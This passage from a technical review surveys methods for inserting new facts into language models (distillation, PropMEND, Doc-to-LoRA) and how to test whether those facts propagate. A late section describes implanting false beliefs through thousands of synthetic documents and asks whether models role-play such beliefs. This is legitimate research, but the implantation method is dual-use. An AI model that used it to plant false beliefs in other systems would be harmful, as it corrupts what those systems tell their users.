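Without that limit, fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-7B to 40.9% on the news but cut its instruction-following score from 80.7% to 65.8% and its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%. With DiSC, the same model scored 77.7% on instruction following and 44.3% on mathematics. Fine-tuning mostly hurt skills that the models had acquired in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It left older abilities largely intact, as if it were returning each model towards its state before post-training. Constraints such as a KL penalty or LoRA reduced the losses in some cases, but the models usually learned less new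 knowledge.

The news questions test whether a model recalls the new fact rather than the outdated one or another plausible wrong answer. They don't test whether it can infer the fact's consequences, so DiSC's lead is evidence only about learning and retention. The scores don't show whether a student that learned from "She will vote in Tokyo" can name the currency of Ines Okafor's country.

### Who writes the training text

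All of these methods compare the models on text from the teacher, another model or a document. At test time, though, the student has to continue from its own text, so much of the work from 2026 has the student generate the training text and the teacher give feedback on it. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, and they call the version with teacher-written text off-policy.

When a student model trains on its own answers, it may learn little about a new fact after getting it wrong early in an answer. Suppose the student starts with "Ines Okafor's national parliament meets in Lisbon". The teacher's predictions differ sharply from the student's at "Lisbon", and the loss there pushes the student towards "Tokyo". But for the rest of the answer both models are continuing a sentence about Lisbon, so their predictions differ little. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge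 Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that on science questions, the divergence between teacher and student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of a student-written answer as in the last. On questions about recent natural disasters, teacher-written text got the student to 78% accuracy with about a fifth as much training as student-written text, although student-written text eventually led to higher accuracy.

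Their remedy is to let the student write by default and have the teacher choose the next token wherever the two disagree by more than a set threshold. On three tasks, this method came within 1.4 points of on-policy accuracy or slightly exceeded it, while computing the loss on 38% to 69% fewer tokens. In a separate test of forgetting, average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 1.4 points with this method, compared with 4.5 for on-policy and 6.6 for off-policy training.

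Other researchers are more pessimistic about on-policy training for facts. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy training did consistently worse than off-policy training on two sets of questions about documents, and was least efficient where the documents contained the most information the student couldn't have guessed. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using random lookup tables as the facts and chains of lookups as the skill. The disagreement with Talaei and colleagues may be partly due to training length, since off-policy training gets ahead early. Results also depend on what the teacher is given. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), an on-policy student reached 89% when its teacher had both the source text and a worked answer, but 75% when the teacher had only the text.

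Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, tried to resolve such conflicts with 1,200 training runs on two models. They varied the source of the text, whether the teacher stays frozen or gradually follows the student, and the direction of the KL divergence. They measured acquisition (accuracy gained on the new task) separately from retention of general abilities. On every task, letting the teacher follow the student faster improved acquisition up to a certain rate and then reduced it, which could explain why earlier papers disagreed about moving teachers. Teacher-written text helped mainly on tasks that contradict the model's existing behavior, such as arithmetic in base nine, and reduced retention very little. Plain fine-tuning had the highest acquisition on most tasks but lost more of the model's general abilities. These tasks teach rules rather than facts about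 entities. If the pattern carries over, teacher-written text should matter more for moving Ines Okafor from Portugal to Japan than for introducing a novelist who is new to the model.

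## Can a model learn an update rule that makes any later fact propagate?

The methods described so far need new training text for each inserted fact, whether implications, practice questions or a transfer set. Meta-learning instead trains an update rule once, in advance, on thousands of facts with known consequences. Training continues until applying the rule to a bare statement makes the model answer questions about what follows from it. Researchers then apply the same rule to facts that were not in its training set. Liu and colleagues built PropMEND this way. Its update rule is a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose outputs change the model's weights.

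PropMEND receives a new fact without any text spelling out its consequences. For example, it might receive "Ines Okafor is a citizen of Japan" and nothing that mentions Tokyo or the yen. If the updated model then answers "Tokyo" when asked for the capital of her country, it has not been trained on that question about her.

### The inner and outer loops

The inner loop performs the update. It starts from the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the text f of the fact, with W for the model's weights:

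L_in = −log p_W(f)

For a single weight matrix, the gradient of this loss has a simple form. At each token i, let uᵢ be the vector that enters the matrix and δᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. The gradient for the whole matrix is then Σᵢ δᵢuᵢᵀ. The hypernetwork, with its own weights φ, turns each pair (uᵢ, δᵢ) into a new pair (ũᵢ, δ̃ᵢ), and the updated matrix is

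W̃ = W − α Σᵢ δ̃ᵢũᵢᵀ

where training also sets the step size α. Working with pairs keeps the hypernetwork to a manageable size. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns has four million entries, but each pair has only 4,000 numbers.

If a vector v later enters the matrix, the update changes the output by −α Σᵢ δ̃ᵢ(ũᵢ · v). The hypernetwork therefore controls which inputs trigger a change, through ũ, and what the change is, through δ̃. The raw gradient might mainly affect contexts like "Ines Okafor is a citizen of" and push the prediction towards "Japan". With a better ũ and δ̃, her name in any sentence would trigger a change that later layers could use to retrieve Tokyo.

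The outer loop trains the hypernetwork to produce such pairs. It tests the updated model on P questions qᵢ about the fact's consequences, with correct answers aᵢ:

L_out = −(c/P) Σᵢ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ) + KL( p_W(· | x) ‖ p_W̃(· | x) )

The second term protects locality by penalising changes to the model's predictions on an unrelated question x. The constant c, typically 0.1, balances the two terms. Training backpropagates the gradient of L_out through the update to adjust φ, then starts the next fact from the original W.

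Most of this design comes from MEND, an earlier editing method, but the inner and outer losses differ. MEND's inner loss is −log p_W(y | x), where x is a question and y is its answer, while PropMEND's inner loop accepts any text. The more important difference is in the outer loss. The first term of MEND's outer loss is −c log p_W̃(y | x′), where x′ is a paraphrase of x, so it falls when the updated model answers "Japan" to a reworded citizenship question, whereas PropMEND's outer loss falls when the model answers "Tokyo" to a question about the capital.

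Once the hypernetwork has been trained, updates are quick. In a test on 50 examples, PropMEND added 102 seconds to the running time, compared with 1,442 seconds for fine-tuning all the weights.

### Controlled RippleEdit

On RippleEdits, PropMEND did better than the other weight-changing methods on questions whose answers aren't in the edit. But many of those questions involve obscure entities. A model that hasn't learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, even if it has learned that he became prime minister. Liu and colleagues therefore built Controlled RippleEdit, a dataset restricted to entities and relations that small models have mostly learned.

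Each item is a short story about an invented person or company and three real entities of the same type. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., spent most of his adult life in South Korea, and retired to China. One question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. The inserted text doesn't mention the dollar, so this is a bridge question. There are seven types of real entity (people, events, languages, creative works, organisations, species and countries), with 189 entities and 38 relations in total.

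The hypernetwork trained on 4,000 stories that used 152 of the entities and 31 of the relations. The test stories have new invented subjects, and three of the four test sets also use real entities, relations or both that training left out. The table gives scores in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of each answer:

| Test set | Before the update | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
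|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In domain | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 51.9 |

Japan is a training country, and Portugal is held out. "Capital" is a training relation, and the religion with the most followers is held out. If the story said that Ines Okafor was born in Japan, a question about the capital of her birth country would belong to the first row and one about its main religion to the third. If it said Portugal, the same questions would belong to the second and fourth rows, respectively.

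PropMEND beat the other weight-changing methods in every row, and in domain it did as well as putting the fact in the prompt. But its gain over the original model shrank from 56 points in domain to less than 9 when both the entity and the relation were new. Prompting still gained 43 points in that case, so the model had most of the knowledge it needed.

In an ablation of a lighter version that edits only five layers, replacing the outer loop's questions about consequences with paraphrases lowered the in-domain score from 56.7% to 10.6%, barely above the 8.0% before any update. The hypernetwork therefore contributes almost nothing to propagation unless it is trained on questions about consequences. Editing the top five layers instead of the five below them lowered the score to 41.2%, as one might expect if the bridge entity has to emerge early enough for the second hop.

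### Coverage at the level of relations

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) usefully explains the purpose of meta-learning. Many settings of the weights fit an edit equally well, so something other than the loss on the edit must select among them. A hypernetwork selects using a preference learned from earlier facts. The results on Controlled RippleEdit suggest that PropMEND's preference is partly general and partly made up of memorized answers about the entities it trained on.

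The training stories have four or five questions each, or about 18,000 in all. The training entities and relations allow only 687 combinations, such as Japan with "capital", so each combination came up about 26 times on average. The hypernetwork could therefore have stored the answers for Japan, such as Tokyo, the yen and the calling code, and learned to attach them all to any subject whose story mentions the country.

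Two results fit this explanation. First, Liu and colleagues trained a much larger hypernetwork, with 3.4 billion weights instead of 163 million, on 30,000 stories:

| Test set | 4,000 stories | 30,000 stories, larger hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|
| In domain | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| New entities | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| New relations | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Both new | 17.7 | 17.8 |

The in-domain score of 98.5% is far above the 63.1% that the model reached with the fact in its prompt. An update that only made the fact as usable as a prompt does would have stopped well short of that. (The comparison isn't perfect, because prompting works less well in such small models.)

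Second, Liu and colleagues measured locality with plain questions like "What is the capital of Japan?". A story about an invented person contains no information about Japan's capital, yet after the original PropMEND's updates, accuracy on these questions rose from 91.2% to 93.6% for in-domain entities and relations, and fell from 89.9% to 83.0% for held-out entities. The updates seem to add knowledge about the entities used in training and slightly damage knowledge about others.

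Stored answers can't be the whole explanation, though. The hypernetwork never trained on Portugal as a bridge entity, so the updated model has probably retrieved the capital itself when it answers "Lisbon". The improvement from 6.8% to 34.7% on new entities is fairly good evidence of real propagation. The result for new relations is harder to interpret because some of them closely resemble training relations. For example, "What is the name of the alphabet or script of {language}?" counts as new, although the training set includes "What writing system is used by {language}?".

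So PropMEND's rule falls some way short of making *any* later fact propagate, because it carries over very well to new facts but weakly to new kinds of consequence. Prompt coverage still matters, but now in the hypernetwork's training. The hypernetwork must be trained on questions about capitals, even though the model no longer needs training on the capital of Ines Okafor's country. This is still a real advance on generating text for each fact, especially for a developer who can predict which relations users will ask about.

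The test is also easier than a typical update in some ways. All the stories come from 14 templates, so the link between the subject and the real entity is always of a familiar kind. None of the country templates mentions citizenship. The subjects are invented, so the update doesn't have to replace an earlier fact, such as Ines Okafor's Portuguese nationality. Liu and colleagues also inserted only one story at a time.

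### Would broader meta-training help?

Thirty-one relations may be too few. A hypernetwork trained on hundreds might learn the general operation of retrieving whatever the model knows about the bridge entity, because storing separate answers would no longer be practical. The scaling experiment doesn't rule this out, because it used more than seven times as many stories but drew them from the same entities and relations. Under the same restriction, scaling had a similar effect on a second base model, Llama-3.2-1B, raising its in-domain score from 76.7% to 97.8% and its score with both entities and relations new from 18.3% to 20.9%.

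Ye and colleagues doubt meta-learning for a different reason. They argue that a hypernetwork must be trained on many high-quality edited models, and that obtaining such models is itself an unsolved problem. This objection seems too strong for PropMEND, whose outer loop needs only questions with correct answers. Such questions are easy to produce in bulk from a database of facts, though it is harder to cover enough kinds of consequence.

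### Hypernetworks that read documents

Other hypernetworks have been trained on far more varied text. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict the result of context distillation in a single pass. The base model reads a document, and the hypernetwork converts the model's hidden states into a LoRA update for its MLP layers. Training minimises the usual distillation loss, averaged over many documents and questions, with the updated model as the student.

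Unlike PropMEND, Doc-to-LoRA doesn't have to compute a gradient for each new fact. Its training data included about 3.2 million contexts, most with ten generated questions. Training for Gemma-2-2B took around five days on eight H200 GPUs.

The resulting updates are fast, and the updated model recalls documents well. On 100 items from SQuAD, it reached 86.6% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt, after an update that took less than a tenth of a second. Ordinary context distillation on 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes per item and reached 65.0%. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the hypernetwork has in effect distilled over many more questions than anyone could generate for one document.

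They also suggest a less favorable explanation, that the updated model has learned to assume every later question will be about the document. When they replaced the SQuAD passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant.", the updated model scored 0.096 on the questions, while the base model scored 0.201 with the same sentence in its prompt. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. The training data contained only questions related to the document, so the loss did not penalize this assumption.

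None of their tests measures propagation in the sense used here. The prompt for generating training questions requires them to be "fully answerable from information present in the given context". Some of the test sets require reasoning, and 2WikiMultihopQA has two-hop questions, but the documents contain the facts for both hops. A document about Ines Okafor's citizenship would lead to training questions about her citizenship, but none about the capital of Japan unless the document named it.

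*Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to a 284-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, by training a hypernetwork to make the model reproduce documents. Its main evaluation also measures verbatim recall. The updated model correctly predicts the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time without the document in its prompt, about 22 points better than the base model.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, tested consequences directly. They used the hypernetwork from *SHINE* (2026), which also turns text into a LoRA update in one pass, with Qwen3-8B as the base model. Their two-hop questions combine an invented first fact with a real second one that the model already knows. The model gave the right final answer 83.0% of the time when the invented fact was in the prompt, but 0.25% of the time when the hypernetwork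 put it in the weights. With the fact in the weights, the model gave the bridge entity in 97.0% of cases, which is like answering "Japan" when asked for the capital of Ines Okafor's country.

A second experiment showed that the model had learned less than even its answer of "Japan" suggested. Zheng and colleagues added a parallel pair of facts with the same relations. In the running example, the text now also says that another novelist is a citizen of Kenya. When asked about the first subject, the model gave that subject's bridge entity in 47.6% of cases and the other subject's in 46.1%. The update had made both countries likely answers to this sort of question without reliably linking either to a person.

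Their analysis of hidden states supports the same conclusion. In separate tests on conflicting facts, they added the hidden-state changes caused by an update to the unmodified model. Adding them at the last token of the prompt made the inserted answer much more likely, while adding them at the subject's name had only a weak effect. If the update had changed the entity representation, the effect at the name should have been stronger.

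Training on a broad range of text is therefore not enough by itself. PropMEND's outer loop trains on questions that need the model's existing knowledge, but only for a narrow range of relations. Doc-to-LoRA covers a huge range of text with questions that the text already answers. A better test of the reply would be to train on questions that need existing knowledge across a wide range of relations.

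### Scaling laws for hypernetwork injection

*Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) comes closest to such a test. They built questions of one to four hops from Wikidata, with 1.25 million training examples. For each question, the hypernetwork usually reads four facts, one from the question's chain and three chosen at random, and produces a LoRA update for a frozen Qwen2.5 model. To answer a multi-hop question, the model must supply the other facts in the chain itself. Training minimises the loss on the final answer, much as in PropMEND's outer loop.

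They found that the loss falls as a power law, L = a·xᵇ, where x is the quantity they scale. A more negative exponent b means faster improvement:

| What they scaled | Familiar domains | Held-out domains | Held-out domains, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.036 |
| Hypernetwork depth | −0.088 | −0.096 | −0.042 |
| Size of the updated model | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 |
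| Number of facts supplied | −0.080 | −0.077 | −0.028 |

Doubling the hypernetwork's width reduces the loss on familiar domains by about 6% (a factor of 2^−0.096), and doubling the size of the model that receives the update reduces it by about 14%. As that model grows, the loss on reworded questions from held-out domains also falls faster with the hypernetwork than with LoRA fine-tuning (exponent −0.083) or full fine-tuning (exponent −0.069).

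The second column gives the reply some support, because a wider or deeper hypernetwork helped about as much on held-out domains as on familiar ones. In PropMEND, by contrast, scaling had almost no effect when the entity and relation were both new. But the base model already knew the three held-out domains (philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering) relatively well. The exponents for reworded questions were also much closer to zero, which suggests that part of the improvement depends on familiar phrasing.

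More fundamentally, these results don't show whether the model inferred the consequences from the supplied facts or recalled them. The facts are real, so the model may have known many of them before the update. It could then answer a question about the capital of a real person's country without using the supplied fact. Dhankhar and colleagues exclude knowledge editing from their scope, and their scaling laws describe the average loss over questions of all lengths, so an improvement on one-hop questions could account for much of the trend. They also leave open whether the approach supports deeper chains of reasoning.

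## How can a test tell propagation from a wider set of trained prompts?

The results for most of the other methods are as ambiguous as Dhankhar and colleagues' scaling laws. A model that correctly answers a question about a consequence may be repeating the inserted sentence, repeating text that another model generated from it, or showing a new tendency to mention Japan. Each explanation predicts that the model will fail on some kind of question, so a test can rule it out if researchers score those questions separately.

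### Is the answer in the inserted sentence?

Liu and colleagues checked how many RippleEdits questions a model could answer by copying from the edit. In their test split, 31.9% of the questions are what they call verbatim, meaning that the correct answer appears word for word in the inserted sentence. All the Compositionality II and Subject Aliasing questions are verbatim, as are 55.2% of the Logical Generalization questions. Only 11.7% of the Compositionality I questions are verbatim. This type includes the question about the capital of Ines Okafor's country.

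The table gives their scores, in percent, for Llama-3.2-1B on questions whose answers depend on the edit:

| Method | Verbatim (1,373 questions) | Non-verbatim (1,586 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Continued pretraining | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |

Continued pretraining, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the inserted sentence, made the model far better at questions it could answer by copying and slightly worse at non-verbatim questions. A single average over all 2,959 questions would hide this difference. Continued pretraining would score about 39% and putting the fact in the prompt about 29%, although only the prompt helped with non-verbatim questions.

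The non-verbatim score rules out copying from the edit, but few other explanations. PropMEND's hypernetwork trained on 3,686 other edits from the same dataset, so its training covered the same kinds of consequence. It also raised accuracy from 27.7% to 35.4% on non-verbatim questions whose answers the edit should not change. Learning that Ines Okafor is Japanese can't help a model recall an unrelated fact about her, so that gain must come from something else, perhaps familiarity with the dataset's usual answers. Some of the 13-point gain on consequences may have the same source.

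The scores are low even with the fact in the prompt, partly because such a small model doesn't know many of the obscure entities in RippleEdits.

### Is the answer in the generated text?

If a method trains on generated text, researchers also need to check whether that text contains the answer. The usual score on MQuAKE, multi-hop accuracy (M-Acc), makes this difficult. It is the share of multi-hop questions that the updated model answers correctly, whichever fact in the chain the edit changed. If the edit changed the last fact, the answer is the inserted object itself.

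Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, sorted the two-hop cases by the position of the edit. Of the 300 cases used to test Qwen2.5-7B, 241 have the inserted object as their answer. A model that got only those right would score 80%. Plain fine-tuning already gets 81% to 89% of such questions right on the three models Shi tested.

Shi then collected 213 bridge questions (called two-hop-curse questions in the paper), in which an edited first fact leads to an unedited second one. Each cell gives M-Acc and then accuracy on the bridge questions, in percent:

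| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 71 / 30 | 68 / 30 | 67 / 30 |
| CaKE | 75 / 27 | 75 / 34 | 73 / 31 |
| Self-distillation | 70 / 34 | 73 / 38 | 75 / 38 |
| Model's own knowledge | – / 54 | – / 51 | – / 52 |

The last row is the unedited model's accuracy on the same chains with their original facts. These models succeed only about half the time when they have to combine two facts without writing out their reasoning, so a perfect score after an update is not a reasonable expectation. The 95% intervals extend about six points either side of each bridge score, so noise could explain the small differences among the three training methods, but not the gap between their scores and the last row.

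Composition retention makes this comparison on the chains that the model could manage before the update. In symbols,

CR = (chains answered correctly both before and after the edit) / (chains answered correctly before the edit)

"Before" refers to the chain with its original fact, so the correct answer changes from "Lisbon" to "Tokyo". Plain fine-tuning retains 35% to 37% of these chains, CaKE 32% to 38%, and self-distillation 42% to 45%. One weakness of composition retention is that it also falls when the model loses a memorised shortcut. The unedited model may have linked the person's name directly to "Lisbon", without going through Portugal, because the two appeared near each other in its original training data.

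These results weaken the earlier case for CaKE, which rested on its large lead over plain LoRA training in Yao and colleagues' own test. Shi trained the plain fine-tuning baseline on six paraphrases of each edit, and trained CaKE on the same sentences plus its practice questions. CaKE led by only four to seven points in M-Acc and had no consistent lead on bridge questions. The two tests differ in other ways (the earlier one included chains of three and four facts), but much of CaKE's original advantage probably came from training on extra paraphrases.

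The self-distillation row is also far below the 85% to 89% that Gao and colleagues reached on MQuAKE with their own method. They used much larger models and trained on about 30 generated questions per fact, compared with Shi's five. Either model size or prompt coverage could explain the gap, since fewer questions would cover fewer of the consequences in the test. Size made some difference to the other methods. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain fine-tuning reached 38% on the bridge questions and CaKE reached 42%, compared with 61% for the model's own knowledge.

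The training text can accidentally contain the answer even to a bridge question. Shi found the answers to 31 of the 213 questions in the released edits and paraphrases. For example, the words "which Asian country" gave away the answer to a question about a continent. Without those 31 questions, the score for plain fine-tuning falls from 30% to between 20% and 22%, while the score for the model's own knowledge barely changes. These results imply that the fine-tuned models answered roughly four fifths of the contaminated questions correctly, but only a fifth of the others. Searching the training text for answers takes little work, and excluding the questions it flagged here removed almost a third of the apparent propagation.

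Results also depend on how answers are scored. The standard rule accepts an answer if the right name appears anywhere in a short output. Shi's stricter rule requires the name in the first clause and rejects outputs that also mention the bridge entity or the old answer. Under that rule, the score for plain fine-tuning drops to between 11% and 21%, and the score for the model's own knowledge drops to between 30% and 37%. In 25% to 56% of their errors on bridge questions, models trained by plain fine-tuning or CaKE gave the bridge entity as the answer. Asked for the head of state of the country where the band The Fireballs originated, one model answered "England", the inserted object. That answer suggests the model had learned the word as a response, whereas naming the old head of state would suggest it was still using the old fact.

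A test should include the other kind of question as well as bridge questions. AlphaEdit, an editing method that changes early MLP layers at the subject's name while trying to protect other knowledge, does well on bridge questions (46% to 53%) but has an M-Acc of only 10% to 19%. When the question doesn't name the edited subject, as in "The author of *Low Tide Accounts* is a citizen of which country?", it gets 2% to 12% right. *SUIT* (2025) reports the same split on 100 RippleEdits edits, where AlphaEdit scored 48.2% on Compositionality I and 0% on Compositionality II. A method can therefore make a fact usable only when the question names the person, and only separate scores for the two kinds of question will show this.

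### What could the model do before the update?

Researchers should ask the unedited model each second-hop question on its own, so that they don't mistake missing knowledge for a failed update. Shi's models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts in their chains, so missing knowledge explains few of the failures.

The model used for filtering affects whether methods can be compared fairly. The original RippleEdits procedure keeps only edits that the updated model can repeat, so different methods face different questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns against comparing such scores directly, because between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits survived the filter in its tests. A method that inserts only the easy facts could score very well on the remaining questions. Shi instead filtered the RippleEdits questions by what the unedited model knew and gave every method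 the same set.

The unedited model should also attempt the two-hop questions themselves. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught Llama 3 8B facts linking invented people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and knew about 65% of the second facts, but it answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. It could still guess some answers, although it couldn't have memorised them beforehand because the people were invented. When Shi ran a version of this test, Llama scored 8% before learning the facts and 17% afterwards, while Qwen2.5 rose from 9% to 11%. Llama therefore reached about half of its final score, and Qwen most of its own, without the inserted facts.

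### Matched text and held-out consequences

A method that generates thousands of words about a fact should be compared with a baseline trained on equally many words that only restate it. Otherwise, a better score may come from repetition and varied wording. The comparison between CaKE and plain fine-tuning shows how much difference even six paraphrases can make. Another control is to use training text with the right form but the wrong subject. When Padmanabhan and colleagues did this by giving the teacher another entity's definition, the benefit disappeared.

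A method may beat a paraphrase baseline only because its generated training text contains the tested consequences. To rule this out, researchers have to hold some relations out of the training text altogether. Controlled RippleEdit does this for hypernetworks, whose scores fall sharply on relations and entities absent from their training. Rewording a trained question is a weaker test, because a correct answer shows only that the model hasn't just memorised a string.

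In an unusual control, Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on facts it could already recall. The test questions kept the bridge entity of each fact but used second relations held out of training. On questions where the model could recall both facts separately, its accuracy was 75% before fine-tuning and 57% after fine-tuning on paraphrases of the first fact. The training contained no new information, so the drop can't come from missing knowledge or resistance to a false claim. Training the model to state a fact apparently made it worse at using that fact to answer other questions.

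### With and without written reasoning

Once a model has written "She is a citizen of Japan", it can use the fact as if it had been in the prompt. Success with written reasoning therefore shows that the model can recall the fact when needed, but not that it forms a usable intermediate representation of Japan when it answers directly.

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of facts, such as one in which Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained models on the individual facts of every chain in separate documents. For 450 chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, with both step-by-step and direct answers. They then tested the models on the other 243. All four models, including GPT-4o, did well when they reasoned step by step but were at chance when they answered directly.

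This is also fairly direct evidence that practice with some facts does not teach a general skill of using others in direct answers, since practice on 450 chains, each in 30 wordings, taught no such skill. However, both facts in these chains were new, which makes the task harder than combining Ines Okafor's new citizenship with the familiar capital of Japan.

Researchers should report accuracy both with and without written reasoning, since neither score reliably predicts the other. Written reasoning improved the models' accuracy in this experiment, but it lowered the accuracy of Gao and colleagues' students when they had trained on final answers alone. The score with reasoning may be more useful to a developer whose model always reasons before answering, but direct answers are better evidence of what training did to the entity representation.

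### Did everyone else become Japanese too?

Locality, which researchers usually treat as a separate goal, is also necessary for interpreting a correct answer. If the updated model outputs "Tokyo" for every novelist, that output for Ines Okafor is not evidence that the model has linked her to Japan.

This worry is realistic, because an edit damages answers to similar questions the most. After a single edit, Shi asked questions with the same relation about other subjects, which the unedited model had answered correctly. Plain fine-tuning preserved only 26% to 42% of these answers, CaKE 25% to 39%, and self-distillation 33% to 43%. The three methods preserved 65% to 83% of answers about unrelated facts. Each test question about Ines Okafor should therefore be paired with the same question about someone whose citizenship hasn't changed.

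### Using a fact without a question about it

These tests all have short answers. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether models use an implanted fact in longer tasks. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group) to subtle technical errors and egregious falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

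For each fact they wrote a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true. Another model turned it into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, of about 500 tokens each. Llama then trained on these, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. This is synthetic document fine-tuning. The generality tests, illustrated with the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, were:

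- **Downstream tasks.** Write the code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe.
- **Causal implications.** Describe the temperature-related safety rules of a commercial bakery, in reply to a question that doesn't mention the claim.
- **Fermi estimates.** Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better, and ambiguous answers didn't count. Models trained on the documents usually acted on the claim in downstream tasks, except when it was egregious, and the effect extended to implications and estimates. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked on these tests. AlphaEdit did poorly, although using it required converting each long description into many one-sentence edits, which it wasn't designed for.

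Differences in training and testing explain most of the apparent conflict with the two-hop results, in which fine-tuned models could barely get from a person to the capital of that person's country. The oven programmer can write "450°F" before using it, so these tasks resemble two-hop questions with written reasoning. The judge's question is also easier than producing one particular name. Slocum and colleagues used far more text, too. Their models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, whereas plain fine-tuning in Shi's experiments used seven sentences.

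The documents also put the claim and its implications side by side. Balesni and colleagues found that when both facts of an invented chain appeared in the same training document, models could answer some of the two-hop questions directly, but none when the facts were in separate documents. They suggest that a model that sees both facts together can learn to go straight from the first entity to the last, without the bridge.

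Prompt coverage could therefore still explain some of the open-ended results. For example, one false claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Its universe context already states that high-frequency trading firms build this behaviour into their algorithms. One downstream task asks the model to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm and mentions that traders' orders cluster at certain levels. The trained model recommended a Fibonacci model and cited the invented researcher from the context, which applies the training text faithfully but is hardly a new inference.

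Other results are harder to explain as matches to trained prompts. The documents were all in English, but the models answered direct questions just as consistently in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Belief in the inverse cube law also changed some models' estimates of the chance of finding exoplanets, though only a search of the 40,000 documents could rule out that some of them discussed exoplanets.

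Slocum and colleagues also varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. Paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on the generality tests. They conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim into what it knows. Diverse documents also cover more situations and mention more consequences, which would produce the same result. Replacing every document that touches on a tested implication with one that doesn't would distinguish the two explanations.

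Open-ended tests also need their own locality check. Early versions of the training made models bring up the implanted claim in answers to only distantly related questions. Such a model will seem to apply the claim wherever it is relevant, because it mentions the claim everywhere. Adding ordinary web text to the training data and starting each synthetic document with a marker that the loss ignores reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

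It is also unclear whether the model treats the claim as true or plays along with it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that role-play and dependence on context remain concerns for beliefs implanted in this way. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple role-play. Their trained models mostly kept to the claim when told to scrutinise it and reason from first principles, while models told to pretend did not. But the worry about context is justified in at least one case. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

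### Which consequences ought to change?

Every test so far needs an answer key, and Hase and colleagues argue that for many edits nobody can write one. The right conclusions depend on background beliefs, which editing benchmarks don't measure, and the edits come without context. Someone told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so, and might reasonably refuse to believe it. Some consequences are also matters of degree. If biologists classify a newly discovered species as a vertebrate, that should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

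The objection is especially strong against tests that look for traces of the old fact. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) asked edited models series of linked questions to see whether the answers would lead back to the replaced fact. In their case study of AlphaEdit, the answers still led back to it in more than 80% of the samples. One edit, for example, moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to another school, Ilvermorny. If the model still places him in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, a user can reconstruct the old fact.

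Something in that chain should probably change, but the edit doesn't determine what. Perhaps Harry was never in Gryffindor, or Ilvermorny has a house of that name. In the Okafor case, the chain from Porto to Portugal should stay the same, because people can change citizenship without changing where they come from. A test that counted it as a leak would penalise a correct answer.

Hase and colleagues address this with an artificial setting in which the correct probabilities are known exactly. They generated sentences about entities from Wikidata, with built-in dependencies such as a place of birth making a certain citizenship more likely. They trained a small language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the probability that each related statement should have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently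 diverged from these. This test handles uncertain consequences properly, but only for a simplified world and a model built for the purpose.

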